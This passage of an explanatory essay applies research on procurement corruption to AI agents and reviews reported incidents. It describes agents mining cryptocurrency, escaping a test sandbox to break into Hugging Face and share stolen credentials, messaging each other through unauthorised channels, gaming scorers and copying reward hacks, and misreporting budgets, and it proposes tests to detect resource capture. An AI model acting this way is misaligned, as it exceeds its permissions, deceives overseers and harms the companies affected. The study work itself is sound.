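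Villages with the usual 4 per cent chance of an audit could not account for 27.7 per cent of their spending on the road, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages where an audit was certain. Most of Olken's estimates of the fall are between 7.5 and 9 percentage points, though one is only 4.8. Village officials had claimed for materials and labour that never went into the road but had hardly inflated prices, so a study that compared only prices, as the Italian one did, would have missed the theft.

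Audits might also have led villages to choose better builders, which would have reduced waste rather than theft. Olken checked this by looking at features of the road that depend on skill but cost little, such as how well the builders had compacted it and the size and shape of the rocks. These did not improve. Only the volume of material, which is expensive, seems to have changed, and that suggests less theft.

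Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because punishment was much less certain than inspection. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or improper tenders, and would not have proved a crime. Audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent in those villages.

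Some officials may have switched from stealing to giving their relatives paid work, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. Overall, about 30 per cent of households had someone working on the road for pay. There is no clear sign that other well-connected villagers also got more work, as they should have if relatives were hired for being more reliable. If this was favouritism, it was less profitable than stealing, since the relatives had to work on the road.

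Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and some of these also received anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points. Labourers who came to the meetings had a personal reason to check that wages were paid, but nobody had much personal reason to check how much gravel was delivered.

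Each audit cost about $500 and left the village $245 better off after all costs, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in field experiments.

### When officials stop buying

The Indonesian villages had already won their funding and had a road to build. Officials who can choose whether to spend can also avoid trouble with auditors by buying less.

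Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by lottery and audited how they spend federal grants. DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* (2016) describes a study of the programme by Guilherme Lichand, Marcos Lopes and Marcelo Medeiros. The audits greatly reduced over-invoicing and rigged purchasing in health spending. But hospital bed supply and immunisation coverage got worse, and spending fell so much that corruption per dollar spent went up.

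An example shows how that last result is possible. Suppose a town spends 100 on health and officials steal 10. After an audit, it spends 60 and they steal 7. The stolen share has risen from 10 per cent to nearly 12, and the town gets 53 worth of health care instead of 90. An evaluator who looked only at the amount stolen would call the audit a success.

In *The Dark Side of the Contract*, Lichand and Fernandes (2019) tracked spending and over-invoicing in individual contracts in the state of São Paulo from 2011 to 2015. When a purchasing official had been audited but the supplier had not, spending on the contract was up to 29 per cent lower and over-invoicing was at least 29 per cent less likely. However, audited suppliers moved their business to other towns, where over-invoicing became at least 47 per cent more likely. For federal and state grants, audits would appear to make over-invoicing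 about 6 per cent less likely if this movement were ignored. After accounting for it, Lichand and Fernandes estimate a rise of 0.65 per cent, close to no change.

Officials might cut spending because they can no longer profit from it, or because they fear that auditors will treat an honest mistake as corruption. The government had also trained officials in some randomly chosen municipalities to manage public money, which let Lichand and Fernandes look for the second motive. The trained officials made fewer invoicing and billing mistakes and did not cut spending on new contracts, so fear of mistakes seems to explain part of the cuts. But after audits, over-invoicing rose in existing contracts, and it rose most among the trained officials. Lichand and Fernandes infer that these officials had learned which contracts auditors were less likely to examine.

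A third motive is electoral. Diaz (2023) argues in *Mayors Reduce Spending in Response to Increased Monitoring to Minimize Electoral Backlash* that Brazilian mayors spend less under scrutiny to give voters less to punish them for. Whichever motive dominates, the people who needed the services lose out.

### When auditors check the better procedure more

*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that audits in Chile led public bodies to hold fewer open auctions and more often choose a supplier directly. The government wanted them to use auctions, and its auditors had expected their visits to encourage this.

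The audit agency ranked public bodies with a secret score, and those just above a cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit than those just below it. The two groups were otherwise similar. Above the cutoff, auctions' share of spending was 6.9 to 8.9 points lower, and the share of direct contracts was 6.1 to 7.7 points higher. Officials justified more than half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies, the excuse hardest to disprove. More of the work went to small, local firms and to existing suppliers.

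The cause appears to be the auditors' checklist. An auction has more steps than a direct contract, so auditors made about 51 checks on each auction and 19 on each direct contract. They found about 4.5 faults per auction and 1.8 per direct contract. Both rates are roughly one fault for every eleven checks, so officials who held auctions got into more trouble without being more careless. In a survey, 73 per cent of purchasing officers said the consequences of such faults were at least as bad as a 5 per cent pay cut.

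For most purchases, the records don't describe the goods precisely enough to compare prices, so nobody can tell whether the switch cost money. Prices rose by 10 to 15 per cent for the few products where comparison was possible and officials had moved away from auctions. The officials need not have taken bribes for this to happen, because they made the switch to protect themselves from criticism.

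Better-designed audits might avoid the problem. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking the same number of steps whichever procedure an official uses, or concentrating on whether the emergency was real. They also suggest auditing direct contracts more often, and the Chilean agency adopted a version of this after seeing their results.

### Giving officials more freedom

If controls can cause waste, removing some of them should save money. Bandiera, Best and colleagues tested this in *The allocation of authority in organizations* (2021) with 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought supplies like paper and pens for government offices. Normally a separate government office had to approve each purchase before the officer could pay, and it could delay approval by asking for more documents.

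The economists randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group got more freedom. Its officers had about $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval, and the approving office could demand only the documents on a fixed list. A second group could earn bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. A third got both, and a fourth got neither.

Giving procurement officers more autonomy lowered prices by about 9 per cent without changing the quantity or quality of what they bought. Bonuses had no effect on average. But these averages cover approving offices that differed sharply. J-PAL's *The Effect of Increased Autonomy vs. Performance Pay on Procurement Officers’ Performance* explains that some held back more than 40 per cent of approvals until the end of the financial year.

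| Approving office | Effect of freedom on prices | Effect of bonuses on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | Down 6% |
| Slow | Down by up to 15% | None |

Officers could respond to a bonus only if nobody else was obstructing them. The monitors may have delayed approvals to extract bribes, so the experiment may have reduced their theft as well as waste. The result depends on whether the officers or the monitors were causing the problem, so it does not show that giving officers more freedom always helps.

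A low price also doesn't prove that an officer is honest, since someone who buys paper cheaply can still take some of it home. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, adds that more freedom could attract dishonest people to the job over time. It recommends combining freedom to buy with rigorous audits afterwards.

A much larger change in Italy also suggests that freedom need not lead to much corruption. Officials there could invite chosen firms to bid for public works below a certain value, instead of holding an open auction, and by 2011 the government had raised that limit from €300,000 to €1 million. Officials awarded 10 per cent of contracts this way in 2006 and 60 per cent in 2012. In *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020) matched more than 200,000 contracts to a confidential list of people the authorities suspected of crimes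 such as corruption. They estimate that firms under investigation won only 0.05 per cent more contracts as a result of the change, while delays fell by 14 per cent.

Competition probably explains why the cost was so small. Firms under investigation were no more likely to win an invited contest than an open one if officials invited as many bidders as the law required. When officials invited too few, these firms were 11 per cent more likely to win. Most of the time officials invited enough bidders, but those under suspicion were more likely to use the procedures that investigated firms tended to win, so the danger came from a minority who used their discretion differently. Being under investigation does not prove guilt, and the list would omit corrupt firms that nobody suspected.

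### What a public price can and cannot do

Publishing a good price doesn't restrict an official's freedom. It was probably the main reason Italian bodies paid 22 per cent less on purchases they made themselves once the central agency had entered a market. Lotti and colleagues also found that bodies saved more on these purchases if they had bought through the agency before. They cite another Italian study, of medical devices, in which published reference prices helped only the less competent buyers.

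Requiring everyone to buy centrally can have drawbacks that a published price does not. Lotti and colleagues describe a study of Italian health purchasing in which central buying cut the price of medical devices by 15 per cent but lengthened delivery times by 20 per cent.

A public price also makes inflated invoices look suspicious, so it is the closest thing in this research to a remedy for both problems. But a benchmark helps against theft only if it covers what the thief falsifies. A public price would have done almost nothing in the Indonesian villages, where officials reported honest prices for gravel that did not exist.

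### What might follow for AI agents

All these studies concern people, so applying them to AI agents requires inference. Broadly, a company should expect that remedies for waste will sometimes make capture easier and that controls against capture will create waste.

Clearer instructions can reduce slack and still leave room for embezzlement. Suppose a company tells its agents that a sales analysis normally needs 700 GPU-hours out of a budget of 1,000. An agent that would have repeated a failing step until the budget ran out now knows when to stop. But a more capable agent that needs only 500 hours could report 700 and keep 200, and its bill would look normal. The benchmark limits what an agent can take without attracting attention, but that amount grows as agents improve unless the company keeps updating the figure. Like the trained officials in Brazil, a more capable agent might also make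 fewer mistakes but be better at spotting what goes unchecked.

Tight limits could go wrong as they did in Brazil and Chile. An agent trained with heavy penalties for suspicious spending might leave useful work undone. If reviewers check every logged step and penalise each fault, training could favour agents that do the whole job in one opaque program instead of twenty steps that a reviewer can follow. This could happen even if the agent felt nothing like a Chilean official's fear for their career, because training would favour whatever drew fewer penalties. Hidden tests, like the verification in Pinter's model, might avoid some of this if they checked the result and not the number of steps.

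A company that considers only average costs can underestimate the risk of letting AI agents work without human approval. Suppose that waiting for approval wastes 100 hours per job, worth $200, and that without approvals an agent disposed to capture resources would take 300 hours, worth $600. Dropping approvals then saves money on average unless the chance of such a disposition is above one third. If 1,000 copies of a model do one job each, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model has this disposition, the company saves $200,000 and expects to lose $600. But that $600 is the average of a 999 in 1,000 chance that the copies take nothing and a one in 1,000 chance that they take $600,000 between them. The calculation also leaves out what the copies might do with the resources they take.

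VoxDev's combination of freedom now and audits later may work less well for AI agents than for purchasing officers. An officer who steals still has a job, a reputation and perhaps a house to lose when the auditors arrive. If an agent has moved money to a wallet only it controls, the company may have no way to punish it except deleting the model, and that threat may not deter it. Later audits therefore make most sense for actions the company can reverse.

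Another approach would restrict what an agent can keep but not how it works. A company could cancel unused credits at the end of each job and block transfers to outside accounts, while letting the agent use its 1,000 hours without asking permission. An agent that wanted the spare hours might then use them on something it valued before the job ended. The company would lose as much money, but the agent would have nothing to use later.

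## What have AI agents been seen to do with resources?

Purchasing officers are only a stand-in for AI agents, and some records of AI agents now exist. The one closest to the example of an agent with 300 spare GPU-hours concerns ROME, a language model built for multi-step tasks such as writing software. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report, ROME's Alibaba-affiliated developers describe an agent that used some of their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. (Mining means running calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with coins.)

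### ROME and the mined cryptocurrency

The developers were not looking for misbehaviour when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like mining, and some looked like attempts to reach internal systems. The developers first suspected a network fault or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that set off the alerts. In one episode, it opened a connection to an outside computer. The developers say the agent had not been asked to do any of this and did not need to do it to complete its tasks.

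The developers say the mining took capacity away from training and raised their costs. They don't say how much capacity it used, how many coins it produced or who owned the wallet that received them. They also don't quote any of the agent's reasoning, and their only comment on motive is the phrase "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use". Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment.

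A post on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, claimed that the model had decided money would help it complete its task. Commenters objected that the developers never say this. "Instrumental" could mean that the agent wanted money as a means to something else, or only that mining was a by-product of how it used its tools. One commenter doubted that the agent was ROME at all. The passage comes from a part of the report about preparing training data, so the agent might have been an older model whose recorded work was later used to train ROME. But the passage also places the events during reinforcement learning (training by reward), which suggests that the agent was ROME.

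The same thread includes a quoted follow-up that a commenter attributes to Alibaba. According to it, a model investigating abnormal processor use on a server simulated a miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". That could explain one episode, but it fits less well with alerts that recurred over several runs whose tasks did not call for mining.

A LessWrong commenter replying to another user, sfv, suggested that the agent had installed malicious software written by someone else. An intruder would want a connection to an outside computer, which is almost useless to an agent already inside the system. The logs don't rule this out, because installing the software would also have been an action by the agent.

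| What may have happened | Who would hold the coins | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mined into a wallet that later runs could use | The agent | Rent-capturing |
| The agent mined into a wallet that no later run could open | Nobody | Wasteful |
| The agent simulated a miner during a security audit | Nobody, if it earned any | Wasteful |
| Malicious software mined for an outsider | The outsider | Wasteful |

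The developers lose computing capacity in every row, so we can't tell from their losses which row is right. The wallet's address and a record of who could open it would help a great deal, but the report contains neither. ROME is good evidence that an agent's actions can divert computing capacity without anyone asking for it, but not yet that an agent kept anything.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

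A second case is much better documented. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, on a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained login credentials, some internal data, four private code repositories and administrator-level control of part of its systems.

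OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, access to more than a thousand transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were stuck on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

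To identify the agents' goals, Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to review the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one goal.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
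| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of these agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for roughly 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

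OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR and Redwood disagree with that emphasis. They told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that the agents could already generate the answer to any task and mostly wanted to convince the scorer that they had found it legitimately. On either account, most of the agents wanted a passing score, which is a consumed benefit.

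The attack was also wasteful. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An employee who helped write the company's analysis noted that the agents ran every destructive command they sent to its cloud systems only as a simulation, which suggests they were not trying to do damage.

### Does access taken to pass a test count as capture?

Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security researcher Alan Woodward argues that they had not, because they did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended, even without a malicious goal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies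 the incident as "unauthorized resource acquisition", because the agents had no legitimate reason to be on the internet.

These judgements concern permission and motive. Capture also requires that the agents could hold what they took, keep it after the task and use it for other purposes. The information they sought about the scorer fails the last condition because it has little use beyond passing ExploitGym. Credentials meet that condition because access to a company's servers could serve almost any goal. On 10 July one agent shared 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials with the others, and agents in separate test runs could then use them.

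Each run ended within days, so whether the agents kept the credentials depends on whether they count as one holder. Copies that share a goal count as one, and a fair amount of evidence suggests that these agents shared a goal, at least in part. They usually passed on discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. The agent that started the message exchange gave its research to another agent that had the same task and a larger computing budget. Some even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. One of these had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it, but went ahead after others urged it to, which an agent that wanted resources for itself would not have done.

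Other agents put their own task first. One agent designed an experiment of this kind but cancelled it because it judged the risk to its own result too high. Only 21 of the 100 agents that joined mentioned helping others as a reason.

From 26 June to 4 July, agents in an earlier ExploitGym test also had administrator control of an internal OpenAI system that supplied software to test environments. OpenAI took the system offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. By 13 July, agents had administrator credentials for the system again, though Wijk and colleagues do not know whether the agents used them.

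Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the clearest example of a resource that remained after its task ended. In a separate test, another internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access. The earlier agents had in effect saved a resource for later use if that model shared their goals, or left it to a third party if it did not.

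Resources taken to pass a test count as capture for as long as agents can reuse them for something else. In this case, agents captured access and held it for days at a time, until people took it away. There is no sign that they kept any money, and it is unclear whether they would have had any use for the access after passing the test.

OpenAI could revoke the credentials, but some of the agents' habits came from training. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. The research model had also trained while agents were already leaving each other unauthorised messages. OpenAI closed that channel in early July, but agents found a new one on 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

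The tests are a poor guide to how often deployed agents would do this. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, and had given some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy. Harder tasks and longer reasoning both made agents more likely to take part. In later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

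### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

One agent in the Hugging Face attack reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how much the example of other agents matters. They involved 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

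Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run some tests on its code. The expected answer in one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were told not to write code that treated the test's inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

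When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's code, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the tests. When agents working alone read the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and instructions without that sentence, 4 out of 68 cheated.

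Seeing a teammate cheat successfully had a much larger effect. When the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated.

Vaid suggests two explanations, and both probably contribute. Acceptance may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same code more often when it was labeled "accepted". The code also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied it even after a rejection.

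Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

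In every case the agent gained a passed test, which it used up at once. Like the Hot Mess study, the experiments therefore can't show whether agents would accumulate resources if they could. The habit of cheating mostly ended with the conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32 per cent if it had not.

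Whether theft would spread the same way is unknown, because every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A case study by Google DeepMind suggests that cheating can take hold without a planted example. According to the technology site tbreak, a group of agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The group then used the flaw to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents tried to stop this, but they had no way to enforce the rules.

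### Shops run by AI agents

Agents that run real businesses can take more than a test score. Andon Labs, a technology company, has put AI agents in charge of several small businesses as experiments. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop had lost $13,000 by late April, although Luna told the newspaper by email that the mix of technology and warmth was "resonating".

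New shops often lose money in their first weeks, and an equally capable manager doing what the owner wanted might have lost some of that $13,000 too. Part of the money paid for the work of three human employees, at $22 to $24 an hour. Only losses that such a manager would have avoided could count as misalignment.

Smaller mistakes are easier to classify. Willison (2026) relays Andon Labs' account of Mona, an agent at a Stockholm café, which ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The staff set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its strangest purchases. This is close to pure passive waste, because the suppliers got paid and the café got food it couldn't use.

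Another agent, Vendo, handled purchases for an office and struggled when dozens of requests arrived at once. According to Fortune (2026), it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before a conference, with the goods arriving just in time. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said the agent was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. False records like Vendo's could also be used to hide theft, but confusion explains them well enough here.

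Value can also go to customers. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes an earlier trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where people quickly manipulated the agent running a vending machine. Anything they talked it into giving away went to third parties.

None of these agents is known to have moved money into an account of its own. This is mildly reassuring, because they handled real money and had some freedom to spend it. But a rare disposition to steal probably wouldn't show up in a handful of shops, and an agent that loses track of its orders may not be able to hide a theft for long.

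### How much of the record shows accumulation?

| Case | What the agents gained | Who held it afterwards | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Possibly cryptocurrency | Unknown | Unresolved |
| Hugging Face and related OpenAI tests | Credentials, data and administrator access | The agents, until people revoked it | Rent-capturing |
| Vaid's experiments | Passed tests | Nobody | Wasteful |
| DeepMind's case study | Credit for unsolved problems | Nobody | Wasteful |
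| Andon Market | Nothing known | Staff and suppliers | Wasteful, if misaligned at all |
| Stockholm café | Nothing known | Suppliers | Wasteful |
| Vendo | Nothing known | Nobody | Wasteful |
| Newsroom vending machine | Nothing known | People in the newsroom | Wasteful |

One of the eight cases shows accumulation, or two if ROME's agent had a wallet it could use again. No agent in the eight cases is known to have permanently kept money, computing capacity or copies of itself. Two other candidates are weaker. Axios mentions an agent that decided without prompting to look for a job, but does not report that it earned anything. Terminal of Truths, the agent whose token holding passed $1 million, accumulated wealth, but not by diverting resources entrusted to it for another purpose.

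Larger collections of incidents cover disobedience and deception of every kind, so their totals don't show what share of the agents ended up with resources. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched public sources for real incidents in which AI systems covertly pursued goals their users did not share. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) puts the total at nearly 700 and gives the unauthorised deletion of emails and files as an example. Such deletion destroys value without giving the agent any resources.

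### How reporting distorts the count

The same researchers' organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, now runs an observatory that records incidents. It had recorded more than 1,600 in 2026 when Eastern Eye (2026) reported on it. The observatory relies on posts on the social network X, most of them by software developers. The total is probably too low, because an incident can enter the database only if someone notices it, realises that it matters and writes about it publicly.

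As with embezzlement, the record probably misses a larger share of captures than of waste. A developer soon notices missing files but may never find out that an agent has kept a few spare credits. Suppose there are 1,000 deletions and 100 captures, and users report one deletion in ten but only one capture in a hundred. The database would then contain 100 deletions and 1 capture, so captures would make up about 1 per cent of the record but about 9 per cent of actual incidents.

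News coverage has the opposite bias, since an agent that mines cryptocurrency makes a better story than one that repeats a failing step. Repeated coverage of one uncertain event can also look like independent confirmation. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that ROME mined cryptocurrency. Its explanation of why the event qualifies cites an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot, which Axios had mentioned in the same article as ROME.

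Developers see more than users or journalists do, but they can still miss a lot. ROME's developers learned of the mining from a firewall, which would not have detected an agent that stored credits without sending unusual traffic. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents probing the research network, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week after the attack.

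A developer can also count the runs in which nothing went wrong and, with enough runs, estimate how often problems occur, which isn't possible from a collection of incidents alone. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs soon after the Hugging Face disclosure, and lists Claude's access to live systems during evaluations as a further warning sign. But reviewers looking for agents that broke out of a test environment could still overlook one that stayed inside it and kept resources it should have given back.

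## How could an evaluation tell waste from capture?

A task score can't reveal that an agent is keeping spare resources for itself. If only 700 of the company's 1,000 GPU-hours go into the sales analysis, the analysis scores the same whether the agent lost the other 300 to a failing step or sold them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) defines agency loss as the distance between the outcome the principal wants and the one it gets. This measure doesn't distinguish waste from capture either. Repeating the task doesn't help, because an agent can waste resources as consistently as it can capture them.

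An evaluator can give the agent a choice that a wasteful agent would make differently from one that captures rents. Economists call this screening, and Rauba and colleagues recommend it for AI agents that misrepresent their aims.

### A cheaper route with nothing to keep

An evaluation could let agents hand the job to a cheaper supplier that leaves them nothing to keep. A capturing agent should refuse because it would lose its gains, but a wasteful agent has nothing to lose and should accept. Prat and colleagues applied the same logic to Italian purchasing officials.

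An agent might also refuse because it distrusts an unfamiliar supplier. To allow for this, the evaluator can randomly assign runs to two groups. In an example with invented figures, a service offers to do the analysis for $1,500 in both groups. In the second group, the service also puts $700 of credits into an account that later runs of the agent can use but the company can't.

| Agent | Company's bill if the agent does the job | What the agent keeps | Accepts the plain offer? | Accepts the offer with credits? |
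|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | $2,000 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Capturing | $2,000 | $600 | No | Yes |
| Efficient and honest | $1,400 | 0 | No | No |

Only the capturing agent changes its answer when the credits appear, so the sign of capture is a higher refusal rate for the plain offer than for the offer with credits. The instructions must make clear that the credits are worthless to the company. Otherwise an honest agent might accept them to save the company money, and the evaluator would mistake it for a capturing one.

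Suppose agents refuse the plain offer 5 per cent of the time and the offer with credits 1 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed in each arm is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.05 − 0.01)² ≈ 280.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the true rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power). The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when events are rare, and a common correction raises the figure to about 330 per arm. Distinguishing a 2 per cent rate from a 1 per cent rate would take about 2,300 runs per arm. With only 50 runs, an arm with a true refusal rate of 5 per cent has an 8 per cent chance of showing no refusals.

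The results can mislead even with enough runs. A wasteful agent that wrongly expects to finish in 700 hours will refuse both offers, though its bill will show the mistake. A capturing agent may accept the plain offer to look trustworthy, especially if it expects bigger opportunities later. The proposed two-arm design still needs testing on AI agents.

### Following each unit to its final holder

Evaluators can also track the resources. They would issue the budget as numbered credits or in a wallet opened for the test, and log every transfer and every program the agent runs. After the job, they would sort the units by whether the agent destroyed them, used them up, still controls them or passed them to someone else. A wasteful agent's resources will have gone into failed steps, a test score or a supplier's account, while a capturing agent will have put them somewhere a later run can reach.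 Evaluators should check again some weeks later, in case a supplier has passed money back.

Some units will go missing even if the agent is honest, so the evaluator needs a measure of normal losses, such as the one Olken got from test roads in Indonesia. The evaluator could run the same job with a simple program whose behaviour is fully known and count the units that go missing.

Access is harder to trace than money, because an agent can copy a password without removing anything. Tracing also doesn't show what the agent is disposed to do. Credits it has forgotten look the same as credits it is saving, until a later run in which it either spends them or leaves them alone. Tracing is already partly in use, since simulated environments can record every transaction. Full tracing would follow resources after the task ends.

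### Handing over a surplus

An evaluation could also give the agent far more than it needs. For a job that takes about 700 hours, the agent might get 1,500, a simple command for returning what it doesn't use, and a note that other teams are short of capacity. A careful agent returns the spare 800. A wasteful one spends them on needless steps or lets them expire, and a capturing one moves them somewhere it can use them later.

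The agent might also spend the extra hours on the analysis. That is waste if the analysis doesn't improve, but may be just what the company wanted if it does. The evaluator can check whether it improves by comparing the agent's work with and without the extra hours.

Storing the hours is ambiguous too, because the agent may want a reserve in case the company asks for corrections. The evaluator can test this by confirming that the job is finished and asking for the hours back. If the agent has 800 hours left but reports only 200, it is trying to keep the other 600 for itself, which is capture.

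Some agents may have learned in training to use up any budget they get. They would spend the surplus at once, so evaluators would not learn whether these agents would save resources they could not spend immediately. An agent might also suspect that a very large surplus is a trap. An agent that returns a surplus of 800 hours might keep one of 30 hours that it thinks nobody will miss, so evaluators should vary the amount.

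This design is also a proposal. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead puts an agent under pressure, for example by cutting its processing power in steps from nearly full capacity to less than 1 per cent. That can show what an agent will do to get resources it needs, but not what it does with surplus resources.

### Deleting the savings

An agent has little reason to save if its savings will disappear. An evaluator could therefore run the same job in two versions and state in the instructions which one applies. In one version, the system deletes the agent's files and cancels its credits when the job ends. In the other, the next run can use them.

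A wasteful agent should behave the same way whether its savings are deleted after the job or kept. So should an agent that builds up a reserve in case the current job overruns, because it would need the reserve before the deletion. Only an agent that is saving for later should save more when its savings are kept.

However, a conscientious agent may also save notes or unused credits for the next run because it expects the company to need them. The evaluator can provide an approved place for these and count only what the agent puts elsewhere. Some agents may not believe the deletion will happen. Others may respond to it by spending everything on a benefit they consume rather than save, such as a higher test score. The company's bill would then be the same in both versions, and the evaluator would have to trace the spending to find the difference. No benchmark described here compares matched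 runs with and without deletion, so this design is also still a proposal.

### Limiting what the savings can buy

The evaluator could also give the agent credits that work only with the company's sales software in some runs, and the same number of credits that work with any program in others. An agent that saves credits for the assigned job should save about as many of each kind, while a capturing agent should save more of the general ones. A wasteful agent has no reason to save either.

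General credits can also be better for honest work. If the sales software breaks, for example, an honest agent might need another program to finish the analysis. The evaluation should therefore use a job that the sales software can always complete.

This design misses an agent that hoards sales credits for a task that never ends, such as keeping a forecast accurate, and refuses to give them back. This is capture even though the agent shows no preference for general credits, and asking for the credits back would reveal it. In a related comparison, researchers varied whether a resource helped with the assigned task, but not whether the agent could use it for anything else.

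### What tests of resource-seeking have found

MACHIAVELLI, an early benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2023), tested for power-seeking in text-based games. Whatever an agent gained disappeared when the game ended, so the benchmark could detect a tendency to seek power but not whether the agent would keep what it gained.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) used more realistic tasks. They put seven AI models in charge of a Linux computer, gave each a series of ten tasks, and repeated the series ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. For each task, they worked out the minimum resources and permissions an agent needed and looked for anything it took beyond that. For example, an agent asked to create an account that can only read log files might also give itself unrestricted administrator access.

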